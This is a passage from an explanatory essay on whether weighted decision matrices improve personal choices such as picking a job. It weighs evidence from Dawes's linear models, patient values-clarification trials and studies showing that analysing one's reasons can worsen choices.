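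### Predictions with an answer and choices without one

In all five of Dawes's studies, the researchers could check the predictions against something such as grades or a later diagnosis. A person who takes Job A never learns how Job B would have gone, and can't easily find out whether a formula would have chosen better. The researchers also knew what they were trying to predict, while the person comparing jobs is still working out what a good job is.

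Dawes argues that a formula can help even when nobody can measure the outcome, as long as people know which factors matter and whether each one makes an option better or worse. His example is a 1974 dispute over whether the Denver police should use a new type of bullet. Two researchers asked policymakers what a bullet should do, then had ballistics experts rate each bullet for stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers made them equal. They found a bullet with more stopping power than the police's existing one and a lower chance of causing injury, and the city council accepted it.

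That result was useful, but it was an easy one for a formula because the new bullet beat the old one on every count, so any set of positive weights would have ranked it higher. The city's acceptance is also stronger evidence that the process ended an argument than that the city chose the best bullet.

The evidence closest to private life comes from couples, whose happiness Dawes predicted by subtracting how often they argued from how often they had sex. Among 30 happy couples, 28 had sex more often than they argued, and all 12 unhappy couples argued more. In a second study of 27 people, this difference had a correlation of 0.40 with their ratings of their own happiness, though neither rate alone predicted those ratings reliably. But the couples were judging relationships they were already in, which is easier than predicting a new one.

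Counting can also influence the judgement it is meant to predict. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, warns researchers to ask couples how happy they are before counting anything. One woman in a later study counted how often she and her husband had sex and how often they argued, and decided to get divorced. That study asked about happiness after the counting and found a correlation of 0.81, which Dawes suspects was partly due to the order of the questions.

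### Trials with patients

Some randomised trials come closer to testing a decision matrix on personal choices. They test methods that help patients work out what matters to them when choosing between treatments with different risks and benefits. *Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 articles describing trials of 43 such methods. These ranged from open discussion to multi-criteria analysis, in which patients say how much each feature matters and a model calculates which treatment fits best.

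Across 11 studies, giving patients exercises to clarify their values reduced the share whose choice conflicted with their stated values by 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 6), compared with giving them no exercise or simply encouraging them to think about their values. The exercises also slightly reduced how conflicted people felt about the decision. Multi-criteria analysis was better than the other methods at matching choices to stated values.

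This is encouraging, but a matrix is built to match choices to stated values. If someone states poor weights and follows the total, the choice still counts as a success. Later regret would be a better test, and the results are mixed. In a trial with 156 people newly diagnosed with prostate cancer, a method that calculated which option fit best reduced regret. A trial of a different exercise, with 374 women who had abnormal uterine bleeding, found no reduction. In at least 18 of the 43 trials, the participants were only imagining the decision.

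A later experiment has a similar weakness. In *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024) asked 282 survivors of other cancers to imagine choosing between surgery and radiotherapy for lung cancer. One group compared 12 pairs of imaginary treatments, and software worked out what mattered most to them. A second group ranked six features, and a third did no exercise before choosing. The group that compared treatments didn't feel clearer about their values or less conflicted, but their choices matched their values more often than those of the group that did no exercise.

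The researchers added that last measure after designing the study. They also worked out people's values from the comparisons in one group and from a ranking in the others, so the measure itself may account for some of the difference. Neither the review nor the experiment shows whether someone choosing a job would be happier a few years later.

### Whether analysing reasons makes choices worse

Some psychologists have found that thinking carefully about a choice can make it worse. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students taste and rate strawberry jams. Students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with expert tasters' rankings (a correlation of 0.11) than students who didn't (0.55).

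In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others rated every feature of every course, which is close to filling in a decision matrix. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler suggest that analysing reasons draws attention to the wrong criteria, while rating many features makes the options look more alike. In the job example, if every score moved halfway towards 3, Job A's lead would fall from 0.1 to 0.05. The order would stay the same, but an error in the scores would be more likely to change it.

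Agreement with experts is a questionable test of a jam choice, because the person choosing has to eat the jam. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) avoided this problem by letting students choose a poster to take home. Students who had thought about their reasons chose a different type of poster, and three weeks later they were less satisfied with it than the other students were with theirs. The researchers think that people who analyze their reasons choose based on features that are easy to put into words, and that their original feelings later return.

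Newell and Shanks think people have drawn too strong a lesson from the jams. The students tasted all five before explaining their reactions, so they may have mixed up the jams or forgotten details. In an early version, five students gave their reasons straight after each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, though five people are too few to prove anything. But the effect also appeared when the psychologist Nalini Ambady showed people short clips of teachers and asked how effective the teachers were. Those who spent a minute listing reasons for each rating did much worse than those who rated at once, counted backwards while watching, or waited for a minute.

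A bolder claim, that people make complex choices better when distracted, has held up badly. In one well-known study, 60% of people chose the best of four cars after a distraction, against 25% of those who had thought about it. Many later studies failed to find the difference. An experiment with almost 400 people found no advantage from distraction, and about 60% chose the best option regardless of method. The people who thought about the cars also had to remember about 40 facts shown one at a time in random order. Newell and Shanks object that these participants couldn't see the facts in a table, which is the main convenience of a decision matrix.

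People may also understand their own choices better than the jam study suggests. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 1,144 participants in all. In three of them, people made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that differed on nine features, then said how much weight they had given each feature. The average correlation between the weights people reported and those estimated from their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films.

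About half of the people choosing homes had used only one feature, which is easy to report. Leaving them out, however, lowered the figures only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. These results make it more reasonable to ask people for weights, but the participants had just made 100 similar choices, and people can know how they chose without having chosen well. Only 40% had weighed all the features as a matrix does. The others had used shortcuts, so even accurate weights would not always have reproduced their choices.

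Analysing reasons therefore seems most likely to do harm when people choose by taste or a quick impression and have trouble putting their reactions into words. Someone choosing a job can describe pay and commuting time more easily than how they feel around a team. To keep a record of that feeling, they can write down an overall impression of each team straight after meeting it, before thinking about criteria.

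### When to use a matrix

Following the total as a rule makes sense for someone who makes the same kind of choice many times, can score the options on facts, and later learns how each choice turned out. For example, a manager who hires for the same role every few months can start with equal weights, keep them the same for every candidate, and compare the scores with how the people hired perform. The scores should come from tests or work samples rather than from candidates' descriptions of themselves.

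Totals are useful for shortening a long list. Dawes knew of four universities that screened applicants by formula and left the final choice to people. The cutoff should allow for error in the totals. If the gap between two jobs' totals is typically off by about 0.36, as in the job example, the person can drop any job that scores more than 0.7 below the top one. Each dropped job then has roughly a 3% chance of being better than the top one. All three offers in the example would stay on the list, since even Job C is only 0.38 below Job B on the curved scales.

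The choice among the three offers is a one-off with no way to check the answer, so the matrix is more useful as a prompt for reflection than as a final answer. The checks suggest a modest preference for Job B, which could change if the person values the raise more than the interesting work or has misjudged one of the teams. Close totals don't prove that the choice is unimportant. If the scores are poor, two jobs that are 0.1 apart on paper can be a full point apart in reality, so it is worth finding out more before treating them as equals.

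Some choices don't need a matrix. If one option is at least as good as the others on everything that matters, no set of weights would rank another above it. If the options can be compared on one real quantity, such as total cost over five years, it is better to calculate that. When people can easily try the options and only their own taste matters, as with a poster for their bedroom, scoring adds work and may make them less happy with the result.
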